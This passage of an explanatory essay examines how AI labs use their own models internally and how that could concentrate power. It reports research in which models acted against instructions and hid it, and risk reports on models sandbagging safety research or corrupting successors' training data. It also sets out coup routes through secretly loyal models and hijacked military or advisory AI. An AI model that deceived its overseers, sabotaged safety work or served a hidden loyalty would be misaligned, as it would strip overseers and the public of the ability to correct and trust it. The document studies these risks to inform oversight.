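# Concentration of power in AI labs: how models used inside the companies could affect government and the public

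## How AI labs use their own models, and what kinds of power are at stake

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI systems and use them in their own work, often before anyone outside has access. One concern in AI governance is that the people who run a lab could gain disproportionate influence over institutions, culture and public decisions. Another is that the AI systems could come to shape a lab's decisions, and through them what happens to everyone else. Judging either concern requires some knowledge of how labs use their models, and outsiders had very little until 2026.

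### Why the lab has it first

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time. An agent is a model set up with tools, such as a code editor or a company's chat system, to carry out a task over many steps. When a program crashes, a chatbot can explain why, but an agent can also open the program, find the fault, change the code, run the tests and report back. One person can run several agents at once, and an agent can start other agents.

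Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The term also covers a lab's continued use of a model after putting it on sale.

Part of the lab's lead comes from the time it takes to make a working model fit for release. For example, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and was worried enough about the model's strength to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got an early version on February 24. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and even then only a small number of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Meanwhile, Anthropic had come to use it broadly, with more permissions and less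 frequent human involvement than earlier models had, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses and the best one it offers to others. Part of the gap exists because labs hold back models they judge unsafe to release, as Anthropic explains on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Labs may also come to withhold models for competitive advantage. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, so a lab that can automate them pulls further ahead and may then prefer to keep its best model to itself.

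That was a forecast from April 2025, and so far the record is mixed. OpenAI was using its Astra model internally in July and August 2026, and the public rollout had begun by September 8, so that gap lasted weeks. But the newsletter The Rundown AI points out that a lead can outlast the release, because researchers who have learned how to hand tasks to a model, and when to step in, keep that skill after everyone else gets access.

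### What the models do there

AI labs use their own models mainly to write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of September 6, sorts the output of agents in the company's research organisation into six phases of work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with marked rises in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

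Non-technical staff also use agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting staff switched to its agent, Codex, for most of their AI use around April 2026. By June, the heaviest users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that personal agents at Anthropic monitor non-technical staff's email and calendars, send them to-do lists and brief them before meetings.

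AI labs also use their models to help make the next ones. The training data for Mythos Preview included text generated by other models. Claude, Anthropic's model family, produces some of the material that teaches Claude about the company's written account of how Claude should behave, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. One product design team at Anthropic used to write short website texts, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 it handed that job to AI and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

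The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI says it has reached the stage of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

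### Counting the agents

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of a lab's daily work, and it comes from the lab itself. It draws on personnel records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. Its best-known figure is that by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked.

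Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the study compared agent-hours with human hours. It counted agent-hours only from sessions that an employee started, added the running time of any further agents those sessions started, and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. It calculated human hours as headcount times 40 hours a week. For the research organisation alone, the ratio of agent-hours to human hours was 19 to 1. An agent-hour is an hour of a program running, which may have replaced a week of somebody's work or produced work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

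Output is a better guide. Commits per engineer, the sets of changes each adds to the company's shared code, reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Sales closed per representative and the number of contracts processed also rose. But Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue grew sharply, and that growth could have raised some of these numbers even without AI.

Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code after the switch. The extra code didn't seem to be worse, since agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same engineer had written by hand in the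 same month and the same part of the codebase. However, engineers chose when to adopt agents, and the design can't rule out that some did so just when they had the most to build. Still, this is stronger evidence than Anthropic's August 2025 study, which relied on staff's own estimates that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive.

For questions of power, the finding about attention is the most important one in the study. About 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions went on agents waiting for a human to respond. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, goes through the results by department:

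| Department | Hours to read one week of agents' output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Engineers and researchers don't have time to read most of what their agents write, so human oversight in a lab does not mean that a person checks every line. Instead, staff build dashboards, write instructions for agents and have one agent review another. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' time, but the figures come from an automated classifier's reading of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so they describe what people use Claude for, not how they spend their time.

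Bot Mutiny also reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, when Anthropic was expected to list its shares within weeks. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic released no raw data and a company seeking investors gains from looking efficient. It gains less from announcing that its staff can't keep up with their agents, which is a reason to give that part of the study more credit than the productivity numbers.

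OpenAI's comparable figure is lower. As of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, based on an eight-hour day. Before June, the agents' total was still below the humans'. The closest comparison is Anthropic's figure of 19 for research, since its figure of 6 covers the whole company, but the two labs counted differently, which may explain part of the gap. The Next Web points out that OpenAI's workplace statistics all come from the company that sells the product. OpenAI also reports, less flatteringly, that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

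### Three kinds of influence

Arguments about labs and power often run together three things that call for different remedies.

People can use a model to gain power over other people. A chief executive with an ambitious plan used to need hundreds of engineers, lawyers and analysts to carry it out, and any of them could object, resign or call a journalist. With AI agents, the executive needs fewer people. According to figures Park reports, Anthropic in its fifth year took in two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age. Stix and colleagues worry that if the strongest models stay in-house, power could build up without anyone outside detecting it until it has begun to disrupt democratic institutions.

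A model can also influence the people who run the lab, even if it has no aims. An agent that compiles a manager's to-do list determines which messages the manager sees first, and one that condenses 400 hours of reading into a page determines what is left out. When people don't have time to check the model's choices, those choices stand by default.

Finally, a lab influences the public through its products. When a lab changes how its model handles a disputed question, the change reaches every user at once, and most of them will never know the lab made a choice.

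### Legitimate and unchecked power

Any successful company has some power, and that isn't wrong in itself. Whether it is a problem depends on how the holder gained it and who can check it.

Power is legitimate when its holder gained it and uses it through a process that the people affected have reason to accept as fair, such as an election, a law or a freely signed contract. It is unchecked when nobody else can find out what the holder is doing, object to it and get the decision reversed. Legitimate power can still be unchecked, since a founder may control a company lawfully and answer to no one.

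Anthropic addresses this risk in Claude's constitution, the model specification that describes how Claude should behave and whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic lists a group using AI to seize power illegitimately among the worst outcomes, and it names its own employees and itself as possible culprits. Under the constitution, instructions carry authority if they come through the company's official decision-making. If a group inside the company tries to bypass that process, Claude should stop supporting the group's efforts to control it. Anthropic also concedes that a fully obedient model would be only as good as the people at the top.

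Critics think this stops short. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that good intentions are no substitute for recourse, a separation of powers and ways to correct mistakes. An essay in Lawfare warns against mistaking transparency for legitimacy and argues that Anthropic's framing understates where the power to shape the model lies. The critics are right on this point, because an official process protects against a rogue employee but does little for outsiders when the process itself goes wrong, unless someone beyond the company can step in. Anthropic accepts that government regulation may legitimately bind it, but this helps only as far as such regulation exists.

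### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a lab called Tern has an internal model that nobody outside the lab can use. One week in March, its staff give the model three jobs.

The first job is a policy document. A legislature is considering a bill that would make labs notify a regulator within 30 days of putting a new model to use. Tern's policy staff ask the model to draft the company's comments. The draft runs to 40 pages, most of them sensible, and on page 31 it proposes replacing "use" with "commercial release" for the sake of clarity. The head of policy reads the summary and files the document. Two overworked legislative aides copy the wording into the bill. The law now says nothing about internal deployment, at Tern or at any other lab. (Real law turns on such words. Stix and colleagues went through more than 20 passed and proposed texts and found that "deploy" could usually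 cover more than commercial release.)

Meanwhile, Tern's next model has answered 50,000 test questions, and the current model grades the answers. People check 300 of them. The current model marks down answers that advise the user to consult a second source. Because the next model is trained to give answers that earn high grades, it will rarely offer that advice to its millions of users once it is released, though nobody at Tern decided that it shouldn't.

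The model's last job is to recommend a release date. Based on the test results, the costs and news about rivals, it recommends April 2 over May 14. The executives have an hour to consider the recommendation, and they agree to it. The earlier date leaves outside testers with six weeks less, and two competitors bring their own launches forward.

Each job looks routine, but the trouble is that the same model did all three. Three employees would at least have had different blind spots. The model's case for April 2 relies on grades it gave. Under its new wording of the bill, no regulator will hear of the successor while it is still in-house and the date is still open. An executive who has doubts and wants a second opinion will quite likely ask the same model.

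Some of this already happens. OpenAI's legal staff use an agent for most of the work they do with AI, and models generate training data for other models. Recommending a release date is furthest from current practice. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and its figures show agents producing very little high-level planning. But those figures measure the volume of text, so they could miss a recommended date, which takes up only one line.

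The Tern case can also involve any of the three kinds of influence, depending on facts that only insiders would have. If the head of policy had asked for a loophole, the change on page 31 would be a person using a model to influence a legislature. If nobody asked and nobody noticed, the model has influenced the lab and, through it, the law. The legislative aides would receive the same 40 pages in both cases. The missing advice about second sources is the lab influencing its users, though unintentionally.

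## The view that a few people could use a lab's models to take power

Tern's head of policy could have gained at most a weaker law from a loophole. Some researchers think that the people who run a lab could one day gain much more, up to control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. Hadshar later covered the problem more broadly in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice.

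In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes control of a state, using AI to do work that once needed many human supporters. Power concentration is a broader term for a small group gaining so much unchecked influence, with or without a coup, that most people lose a real say in important decisions.

The argument has four premises: that AI can replace the people whose cooperation now limits leaders, that whoever builds the AI can make it serve a few people, that a few people can keep the strongest systems to themselves, and that existing checks on power will not act in time. Davidson and his co-authors mean AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. They wrote in April 2025 that no system then came close.

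### People who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to report for duty, civil servants to process orders, and most of the population to keep going to work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. As 80,000 Hours points out, a leader who needs that many people has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Forethought argues that this need for people spreads power through a society, and that AI able to do the same jobs would remove that need.

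Soldiers in established democracies stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same, which is a large part of why coups almost never happen there. But a plotter might need to win over only a few of them. In episode 46 of the podcast *AXRP* (2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why. Nobody wants to fight on the losing side, so plotters mainly have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. Ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup, and 60 removed the president of Dahomey in 1967. Davidson thinks that, by the same logic, secret control of 10% of a country's military machines could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

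Those examples come from states with weak institutions, and taking a capital is easier than running a country. Davidson mentions another coup in Ghana, after which the military government became so unpopular that it handed power back. He replies that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace everyone who stopped cooperating. That would take much more than a few hundred drones, because the ruler would need machines that can run hospitals, ports and power stations. Davidson and his co-authors concede that robots are a long way from matching people at every task. A small automated force might therefore be able to seize power well before AI could help anyone keep it.

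### Fifty billion workers

In a diagram, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 one lab could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system that thinks as fast as a person. The average American works about 1,800 hours a year, while a computer can run for all 8,760, nearly five times as long, so the copies would be equivalent to about 5 to 50 billion workers.

The multiplication is correct, but the number of copies depends on a guess about the brain. Forethought assumes that an AI system in 2030 will need about as much computation as a human brain does for the same thinking. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second, a ten-thousandfold difference. Outside the diagram, the three researchers write more cautiously of "millions or billions" of copies, and a footnote gives a range of 5 million to 50 billion workers. Those figures imply that a lab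 has about 10²³ operations a second available. The table shows how many copies the lab could then run at different estimates of the computation a brain uses, next to the roughly 20 million people who work in research and development (R&D) worldwide.

| Operations a second for each copy | Copies | Equivalent workers | Multiple of the world's R&D workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 |
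| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion | 250 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 25 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million | 2.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | 0.25 |

The diagram covers only the top two rows. In the bottom row, the lab has a quarter of the world's R&D workforce. It could still outnumber everyone else in a single field by putting all its copies there. But it could not outdo the whole world's military research, hacking and strategic planning "by orders of magnitude", as the three researchers claim a lab could.

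The estimate also assumes that every chip runs copies of the model, with none left for customers or for training the next model. It counts an hour of machine time as an hour of useful work. But a new weapon still needs materials, factories and tests, and a billion copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. Each copy might, however, be far better than an average worker. Davidson and his co-authors cite research in which exceptional performers produced about 25 times as much as the median performer. They add that AI could think ten times as fast as people and fit a month of thinking into a day. But the same computers could run only a tenth as many copies at ten times the speed.

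The 2030 date looks less far-fetched than it did, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project have brought forward their dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But coding is only one of the skills a coup would need, and Anthropic's research organisation, with 19 agent-hours for every human hour in August 2026, is far short of even the bottom row. The arithmetic makes a decent case that labour could stop being scarce for a lab, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many workers the lab's models would amount to.

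### Machines that answer to one person

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader or small group above the law or the institution it works for. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because armies and governments will be under pressure to buy systems that follow the law. They worry that leaders will gradually weaken that pressure.

In one of their scenarios, a lab trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but management rejects them, arguing that they would slow the work. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders if they are legal, including an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. In another scenario, a country that fears a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling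 which takes priority when they conflict.

Better rules are hard to write. A system that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives that person too much power, while one that acts on its prediction of how a court would rule could let the judges stage a coup. Forethought offers no clean answer in its appendix on the problem, but advises looking for as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on the system.

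A chief executive would find it harder than a president to gain control of military AI. A president can say openly that the army's machines should obey the commander-in-chief, and may have a legal argument for it. No army would knowingly buy robots that obey a company's chief executive. Chief executives can demand obedience from the AI inside their own labs, but to control AI used elsewhere they would need a secret loyalty, which means a model has been deliberately trained to advance a particular actor's interests without this being disclosed. Researchers have built simple versions, which are easy to detect. Davidson told AXRP that plotters would have to worry about training records, tests by staff and customers, and stored copies of the model that someone might examine five years later with a better method. He suggested that for much of the period of rapid AI progress, their own AI might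 have to advise them that they could get caught.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, offered another reason for hope. A model that can hide its loyalty to an executive can also hide aims of its own. An executive who is 95% sure that it has no such aims still faces a 5% chance of handing the country to the model, and people who run AI labs already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, because a lab that has released a model has already accepted some risk of this kind, and training in a secret loyalty needn't add much to it. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to deploy the model in the armed forces faster than rivals deployed theirs, which does add risk. Davidson had not thought of this and agreed that it could help deter a coup. But it would mostly deter cautious leaders, who are the least likely to attempt one anyway.

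### Who gets to use the best model

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable models. A company leader is better placed than a president to get it, because a lab has exclusive access by default until it releases a model, while a president would have to intervene in the lab's work. A chief executive could also restrict access within the lab, citing security or productivity. Some of these reasons would be good, since fewer people should have access to more dangerous models.

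With that access, the leader could get better advice on strategy, legal loopholes and propaganda than anyone else. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalty more practical, because a lab can hide it from auditors whose tools are a generation behind.

The obvious objection is that competition between labs would keep any one of them from gaining too much power. OpenAI released its Astra model to the public within weeks of using it internally, and several companies have models of similar strength. Hadshar agrees that power may stay spread out if progress stays gradual and customers keep getting better models. The reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a long one, though no lab has pulled away like that so far.

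Forethought's case does not require a monopoly, although a monopoly would make the risk much worse. The risk depends on which individuals can use a model and on what terms. Technical staff often retrain models during research and can produce versions without the usual refusals. Senior executives may have or demand permission to use these versions. Two labs could sell equally good products while one let its chief executive use an unrestricted model with no logging. Benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this difference, so the close race between labs is less reassuring than it looks.

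### Routes for a company leader

In the slowest route to power, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the army buys systems that these models designed, and the chief executive orders those systems to seize power. The army will inspect what it buys, but by then the tampering may be several generations old, and the models may have put a lot of work into making the systems pass.

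A lab with far better hacking tools than anyone else could instead break into military machines that other companies made. It would have to hack many at once, which is more feasible if the army was in a hurry and used the same software in all of them. A third possibility, which needs no robots, is to break into an AI system that most officers rely on for advice and use it to tell them all at once that a coup has the army's support and has already succeeded.

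The last route bypasses the army. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research, then the rest of its work, and makes years of technological progress in months. It takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make a swarm of tiny drones that neutralises key military and government officials.

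Filan asked why arms manufacturers, which already own weapons, have never taken power. Davidson knew of no case. Weapons have needed soldiers to use them, and armies buy from many companies, which would have had to conspire. AI could weaken both protections if weapons no longer need soldiers and one or two labs supply the AI for all of them. The nearest precedents are in the "banana republics", poor countries where a rich foreign company helped arrange a coup.

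Davidson also described a problem with his own argument. A general-purpose model would help design hundreds of specialised systems rather than fly the drones itself. The plotter's control would have to carry over into all of them without being noticed by the contractors who review the designs or the security staff who are already looking for Chinese tampering. Davidson thinks this may prove impossible. An army also has to own autonomous weapons before anyone can subvert them. 80,000 Hours reports that forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030.

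None of this affects the private drone army, but that route requires the most capable technology and is hard to keep secret. Even in the scenario, the government notices the company and tries to break it up, but it acts too late.

### Checks that act too late

People would presumably notice if someone were preparing a coup. Davidson agrees with Filan that a lab couldn't just ask its staff to keep quiet about it. Politicians, judges, generals and voters have power to lose, and Hadshar expects them to fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on.

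Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that if AI starts to improve AI inside a lab, capabilities could rise very fast without anyone outside knowing, and the lab's power could rise with them. As AI replaces employees, there are also fewer people left to blow the whistle.

Regulators of other dangerous products step in before launch. Stix and colleagues looked at the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found limits on who may handle the material inside the company, along with risk assessments and duties to share safety information. They want labs to set tiers of access to their internal models, appoint a board to oversee how staff use them, and brief government agencies before putting a model to use. Governments could offer help with energy and security in return.

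This part of the case relies on missing information, which is its weakness. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders knew very little about internal use in 2025, and not knowing what labs do is not evidence that they are gathering power. Labs have since published much more about their internal use, but they chose what to publish.

A leader set on taking power might also remove the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some, such as the terms of a government contract, are hard for one person to remove. They also think that many people who would take power if they had the chance wouldn't work for years to create it. Labs can also act as a check on each other. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down, so that taking power would require more than one disloyal system.

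### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated in three ways, which may reinforce one another. One is a power grab of the kind already described, and the other two leave the constitution in place.

Economic forces could make a company too rich for a government to control. Governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. At the extreme, a company might "outgrow the world" by holding on to a monopoly and expanding faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. About $50 trillion a year, half of the world's output, is paid for human labour that AI might replace. But according to Hadshar, the company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up much of the benefit of trade and stop its technology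 from spreading. This looks remote, since Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world output. The loss of the tax incentive is the more serious worry, because it could happen without a monopoly.

The third way is interference with public understanding, because people can't resist a power grab they don't notice. Secrecy, speed, AI advisers biased towards the companies that made them, and lobbying tailored to each legislator could all obscure one. Hadshar grants that nobody yet knows how persuasive AI will be, and that this third way is the least studied.

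In one scenario, a fictional company called Apex AI develops a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors are months behind. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with another lab, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the country's computing power for AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models are subtly furthering Apex's interests, but nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, mostly older models from Apex or Paradox, are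 told that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what other council members see, so the executives have no need to seize control outright, though they could.

Elections can continue while a few people take power. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar describes an America in which the candidate who offers the best handouts wins and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

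The Apex scenario is the Tern example on the scale of a government, with one company's models both writing the proposals and judging them. It is more plausible than the coup scenarios because it needs no robot army, but it works only if everyone who matters lacks an independent source of advice. Apex has three of the nine seats, and one credible outside forecast showing that the economy would survive without the merger might have saved the president's proposal. The scenario therefore depends on exclusive access at least as much as the coups do.

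### How likely experts think it is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

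Power centralisation came fourth by average severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carry on as they are, with a margin of error from 12% to 25%. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate was still 11%. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

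The study's 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, because the experts were rating "concentration of power and resources" that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality, which covers far more than coups. A $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, and a bad enough shock to jobs could cause one while democracy survived. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and that the experts disagreed more about risks without a track record, including this one. The study does show that concern about power is mainstream among people who work on AI risk.

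In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson put the chance of such a takeover at about 10% over the next 30 years. On AXRP he gave 10% for the United States and called the number "very made up". He got there by assuming a chance of about 40% for each of a couple of necessary steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working. Those multiply to 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might try.

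### Whether it would be so bad, and whether prevention could backfire

Hadshar considers three reasons why life might still be all right if a few people did end up in charge. AI could make the world so rich that everyone lived better than today's billionaires, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. And the people in charge might be well-meaning, having taken control reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

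She finds none of this very persuasive, and her reply is the stronger argument. A good outcome would depend on the goodwill of people whom nobody could remove, and people willing to seize power are less likely than most to have it. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Past dictators eventually died, and their subjects could strike or rebel, but AI could preserve a ruler's wishes after death and do the work that strikers refused. Even kind rulers might make their own moral mistakes permanent, as the Romans or the Victorians would have done with the same power.

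Trying to prevent a takeover also carries risks. Public discussion of how a small group could take over may give someone the idea, and if everyone suspects everyone else of planning it, some may try to seize power first. Hadshar advises avoiding inflammatory language and favouring work that a plotter can't easily use, such as audits, over detailed descriptions of how to carry out a coup. The report she co-wrote is somewhat at odds with this advice, since it contains several such descriptions.

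Measures that weaken one contender for power can strengthen another. Government oversight makes it harder for a lab's chief executive to seize power, but it also gives a president with the same aim more control over the labs. If the government merged the labs into one national project, no competing lab could check its models for hidden loyalties. Forethought proposes that auditors, government officials, legislators from every major party and a significant number of a lab's own employees all know what its models can do. When a capability is too dangerous to release, several of these groups should still be able to use it or watch how others do. Davidson told AXRP that labs and presidents face so few constraints today that even a single national project could be an improvement if very carefully designed, though he would prefer several regulated labs.

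## The view that the model could come to steer the lab

A lab's leaders could lose control of their company without anyone using AI to stage a coup, if they and their staff left more and more of their thinking to a model. Handover is the transfer of real decision-making authority from people to AI systems. It can be deliberate, as when a company lets a model approve code that nobody reviews. It can also happen gradually and unintentionally, as when managers keep the right to reject a model's advice but stop using it. In autumn 2026, the leaders of several labs argued in public about how much handover would be acceptable.

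### How a model gains influence

A model that filters what a manager reads can influence a decision before the manager knows there is one to make. If an agent that briefs a manager at Anthropic picks 5 messages out of 200 and leaves out a safety tester's complaint, the manager won't know about the complaint and so can't overrule the agent's choice to omit it.

Models also influence decisions by selecting which options managers see. A manager who asks for ways to make testing cheaper might get three plans, each with its cost and risks, and choose freely among them without being offered the option of keeping the tests and launching later. A human deputy would leave options out too, but a manager with several deputies gets different lists from them, while copies of one model tend to produce the same list.

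Leaders rely on code and analysis that they never see. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Most of that code has no bearing on who controls the lab, but labs also use code to evaluate their models. Suppose a lab puts 100 safety questions to two candidate models. Model A skips 20 and answers 76 of the other 80 safely. Model B answers all 100, 90 of them safely. Model A beats B's 90% with a score of 95% if the code ignores skipped questions, but loses with 76% if the code counts them as failures. Executives who see only the final chart won't know that the ranking depends on how the code treats skipped questions.

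When a model grades its successor or writes some of its training data, it can pass on its habits, as in the Tern example. The successor may then grade the next model and pass them on again. People can stop this by checking the grades, but only if they check enough of them and know what to look for.

Claude has had some influence on its own guidelines. Anthropic asked several Claude models for feedback on drafts of the constitution, though people at the company decided what to change. Anthropic concedes in the document that Claude's approval is weak evidence that the text is right, because the company trains Claude on it. Objections are more informative. But a model is unlikely to object to a rule it learned to accept from training on an earlier version of the constitution, so an early mistake could survive repeated revisions.

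Elected bodies have had a smaller role. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) quotes a February interview in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that representative government could have input into the constitution. Amodei said he wouldn't do this today because legislation is so slow.

None of these routes requires a large bias. Suppose a lab makes 1,000 decisions a year, and human error pushes each one a step towards more or less caution at random. Most of the errors cancel out, and the typical net drift is about 32 steps (the square root of 1,000). If a model instead tilts every decision a tenth of a step in the same direction, the drift is 100 steps. Real decisions don't add up so neatly, and somebody might notice the trend. But a reviewer who looks at one decision at a time would find the model's tilt much harder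 to spot than an ordinary human error.

### Good advice, hidden aims and open permission

A model can gain influence just by doing its work well, even if it has no aims of its own. People may start to defer to it, adopting its choices instead of making their own judgments. This is often reasonable. If a model's last 50 recommendations were right, checking the next one seems like a waste of time. But people who stop checking may get out of practice and be unable to tell when the model is badly wrong.

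A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately use the same trust to steer the lab. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) found that some frontier models in simulations acted against their instructions and hid it. A misaligned model would be hard to tell from an honest one, because giving good advice would be its best way to earn trust. One clue might be mistakes that tended to weaken monitoring of the model or keep it in service longer.

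Anthropic considers this danger in its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The company counts it as sabotage if a model tampers with an organisation's decision-making in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It examines routes such as holding back effort on safety research, corrupting the training data of later models and distorting decisions inside a major government. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but not negligible, partly because it had found no sign that the model had consistent harmful goals.

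That is a company's assessment of its own model, which Anthropic has since surpassed. The definition of sabotage is also narrow. It excludes a well-meaning model whose advice everybody follows, however much that model comes to determine what the company does. A lab could therefore pass a sabotage assessment despite having handed over much of its judgment to a model.

People can also give a model authority openly, under a written rule. This influence should be the easiest to control, since somebody can read the rule and withdraw it, but permissions accumulate. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to refuse. The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, similarly argues that each delegation can be rational even as people keep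 formal authority but lose effective control.

McKee's definition of control is useful because it is demanding. It requires someone who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and who stands to lose something by keeping quiet. Tern's executives could have rejected the April 2 release date, but they had an hour to decide and the test results were based on the model's own grades, so they could hardly have noticed a problem. By McKee's standard, they were not in control even though they made the final decision.

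McKee wants labs to assign a named person to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out, and to give a supervisor the authority to stop the system. McKee also wants labs to publish how long they take to build something and how long they take to check it. Anthropic estimates that reading one week of output from its engineering and research agents would take 424 hours. That is a rough measure of checking time, though reading is only the start of checking.

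### An institution that runs on AI labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence even if there were no misaligned model or careless rule for investigators to find.

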